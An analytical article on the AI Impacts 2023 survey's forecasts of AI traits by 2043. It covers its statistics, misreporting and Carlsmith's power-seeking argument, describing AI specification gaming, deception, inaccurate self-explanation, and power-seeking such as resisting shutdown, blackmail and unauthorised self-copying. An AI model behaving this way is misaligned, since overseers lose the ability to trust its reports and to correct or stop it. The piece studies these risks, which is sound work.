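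Grace and colleagues name five of the traits in their text and show all eleven in a chart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, names a sixth, about deception. Three students, Zach Cao, Ian Stedham and Alex Herzog, name a seventh, about self-improvement, in slides on the results of Grace and colleagues. These are the seven, roughly from most to least likely:

| Trait of at least some systems in 2043 | Answers |
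|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending it | Median "even chance" or higher |
| Make design improvements to increase their own performance | Median "even chance" or higher |
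| Can be trusted to accurately explain their actions | Median "even chance" |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below "even chance" |

The other four traits ranked between the top two and the bottom three. At least one of them presumably concerns jailbreaking, which none of these seven covers.

The margin of error on the top two shares is about 3 points, so neither trait clearly leads. Respondents were also less certain than the high shares suggest. For any given trait, at most 55% chose "very likely" and at most 55% chose "very unlikely", so at least 45% put the chance of even the top-ranked trait at 90% or lower.

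### How the traits bear on risk

An AI that can talk like an expert on most topics can help people who have no expert to ask, including people who want to build a weapon. In another part of the survey, 73% of 1,345 respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Jailbreaking makes this danger worse because it bypasses safety rules, which are one of the main things that stop a model from giving such help.

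Surprising behaviour matters because developers can test only for problems they have thought of. Deception and inaccurate explanations make AI systems harder to supervise, since supervisors rely partly on a system's reports about its own work.

Self-improvement could speed up AI research until people can't keep up with it. AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of these respondents, 53% gave the argument at least an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

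Self-improvement came near the bottom of the list, which is odd because respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could download an existing language model and, without human help, train it further until it did better on some benchmark. A system that can do this could presumably improve a copy of itself. Respondents may have imagined something more ambitious when they read about design improvements, such as an AI inventing a new kind of model and transferring itself to it.

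### Harmless and harmful readings

No more than 18 respondents, under 3%, answered "I don't understand" for any one trait. But several of the traits cover both good and bad behaviour, so respondents who understood the wording could still have pictured different things.

An unexpected way to achieve a goal could be a clever proof that no mathematician had thought of. It could also be what researchers call specification gaming, which is technically completing a task while defeating its purpose. For example, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models that used a planted shortcut to earn full marks for wrong answers. The 82.3% figure doesn't separate respondents who expected clever solutions from those who expected cheating, and many probably expected both.

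Surprise is just as ambiguous, and it depends on the observer. Behaviour that amazes a member of the public may be familiar to an engineer. People also get used to things, so AI behaviour that would have astonished them in 2023 could seem ordinary by 2043.

AI Impacts worded the deception trait more carefully than the power trait. The deception trait covers only deception that humans didn't intend, which excludes a poker program designed to bluff. The power trait has no such limit. Read literally, "take actions to attain power" could cover an AI agent that makes money for its owner or rents more computing time with permission, and it would be surprising if no leading system did that by 2043. The low ratings suggest that most respondents took the phrase to mean an AI system gaining power that nobody meant it to have.

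### How little "at least some" requires

Suppose there are 20 state-of-the-art systems in 2043, and each independently has an 8% chance of having some trait. The chance that at least one of them has it is

1 − (1 − 0.08)²⁰ ≈ 0.81,

or 81%. A respondent could therefore answer "likely" while expecting that any given system almost certainly lacks the trait. If "some" means at least two systems, the chance falls to 48%. If all 20 systems are so alike that either all or none have the trait, it is only 8%. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, because companies copy each other's methods but don't train identical models.

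The low bar makes sense for dangerous traits, since one system that deceives people or seeks power could do a lot of harm. It is much less useful for good traits, because most users are no better off if only one model in 2043 can be trusted to explain its actions.

VentureBeat dropped this condition when it reported that a large majority of participants thought "models would be able to" find unexpected ways to achieve goals, talk like experts and frequently surprise people. This wording turns a forecast about at least some of the best systems into one about models in general. It also presents behaviours as abilities, which makes little sense for the last trait, because frequently surprising people isn't a skill. Readers also couldn't tell that the 82% included everyone who put the chance above 60%.

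Grace and colleagues are partly responsible for the mistake. In the preprint, they state the condition when they introduce the question but omit it when they list the three shares, writing only of "state-of-the-art AI systems in twenty years". The journal version includes the condition but not the three shares. AI Impacts didn't include the traits among the six highlights on its blog, which may be why so few reporters noticed them.

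### Early signs of these traits

Some AI systems arguably already had the leading trait, finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, when respondents rated it in 2023. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), published in the same month as the survey, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system achieves a goal through a trick its designers didn't foresee. The 17.7% of respondents who didn't call this trait likely may have had cleverer behaviour in mind.

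There were already examples of AI deception too. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) published a collection of them in *AI Deception* two months before the survey, and Grace and colleagues cite it. Mowshowitz thought this trait was almost certain to appear, asking "how could that possibly not happen by 2043?"

The AI Index reported in April 2024 that AI had already overtaken people on several tests of English understanding and visual reasoning. Passing such tests isn't the same as being able to talk like an expert on most topics. But that trait requires only conversation, so a system could have it and still be unable to do an expert's job.

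Showing that AI systems *frequently* surprise people is harder. It would require knowing how often a system does something surprising across all its uses, which a collection of striking examples can't show.

Early behaviour also doesn't strictly settle whether AI systems will have a trait in 2043, because developers could remove it by then. But they would have to remove it from every state-of-the-art system, or all but one, because the bar for counting a trait as present is low.

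### Power-seeking

Grace and colleagues call power-seeking "arguably the most sinister" of the traits because of its part in an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, who set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument has six steps:

1. It becomes possible to build highly capable AI systems that can make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
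3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

The third and fourth steps depend on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Even if a system doesn't want power for its own sake, if it has the wrong goal and is capable enough, it has a reason to gather money and computing resources and to stop people from switching it off, because these help it achieve that goal. *Summary: Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith* gives other examples, including blackmailing or manipulating people and making unauthorised backup copies.

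The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps happening, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of all six. If each were 70%, the product would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still think that all six probably won't happen.

The survey's trait is a much weaker condition than Carlsmith's fourth step, because it doesn't require any damage. A respondent who gave the trait a 30% chance could not consistently give more than 30% to severely damaging power-seeking in 2043. At least half of the respondents put the trait below 40%, so their answers imply that this part of the argument was less likely than not on that timescale.

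Their answers to another question seem hard to reconcile with this. AI Impacts showed respondents a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 86% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. If Russell is right, we should expect at least some leading systems to take actions to attain power once they are capable enough. Respondents may have thought that this would take longer than twenty years, or that developers would prevent it. They may also have been more convinced by the rest of the passage, which is about how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals.

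Mowshowitz objects that the trait ratings are "not even close to a consistent set of probability distributions" and asks readers to consider which traits imply which others. His suspicion is fair but hard to prove from group results. A trait must be at least as likely as any trait that strictly implies it, but none of the seven strictly implies another. For example, finding unexpected ways to achieve goals makes power-seeking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A better test would be to check in the anonymised data how individual respondents rated related traits.

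The evidence available in 2023 gave respondents some reason for caution. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, which drew on published research, interviews with AI researchers and a new database of examples, described the evidence as "concerning but inconclusive". There is strong evidence of specification gaming, but it shows only that systems can pursue the wrong goal, which they can do without seeking power.

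More direct evidence would be a system gathering money, computing resources or access that nobody meant it to have, or resisting attempts to switch it off. Such a system would have the survey's trait, even on the sinister reading, but it would not satisfy Carlsmith's fourth step unless it also did enormous damage.

### Forecasting twenty years ahead

Another forecast from the same survey gives a rough idea of how far to trust these answers. AI Impacts asked when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave this a 50% chance of being possible by about 2050, 27 years after the survey. That was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

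If the chance were the same every year, this forecast would imply a chance of 1 − 0.5^(20/27), or about 40%, by 2043. So respondents as a group thought the AI systems in the trait question would, more likely than not, still be unable to solve such a problem.

Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at *every* task by 2047, which looked strange even at the time because they didn't expect a machine to solve a famous mathematics problem until three years later. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. AlphaProof's silver medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, only nine months after the survey, suggests that respondents may have underrated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, although competition problems are much easier than a Millennium Prize problem.

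Only about 250 people gave the mathematics forecast, because each respondent saw four of the tasks. Researchers also don't always underestimate the pace of progress. Grace and colleagues compared 18 task forecasts with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, so the things respondents expected in 2043 may not all arrive decades early.

Still, the mathematics forecast matters for traits that depend mainly on capability. If respondents pictured the AI systems of 2043 as less capable than they will be, those systems are more likely to converse like experts and improve themselves than respondents thought, and the first step of Carlsmith's argument is also more likely to hold. The same mistake would matter much less for whether AI systems will explain themselves accurately, because more capable systems aren't necessarily more honest.
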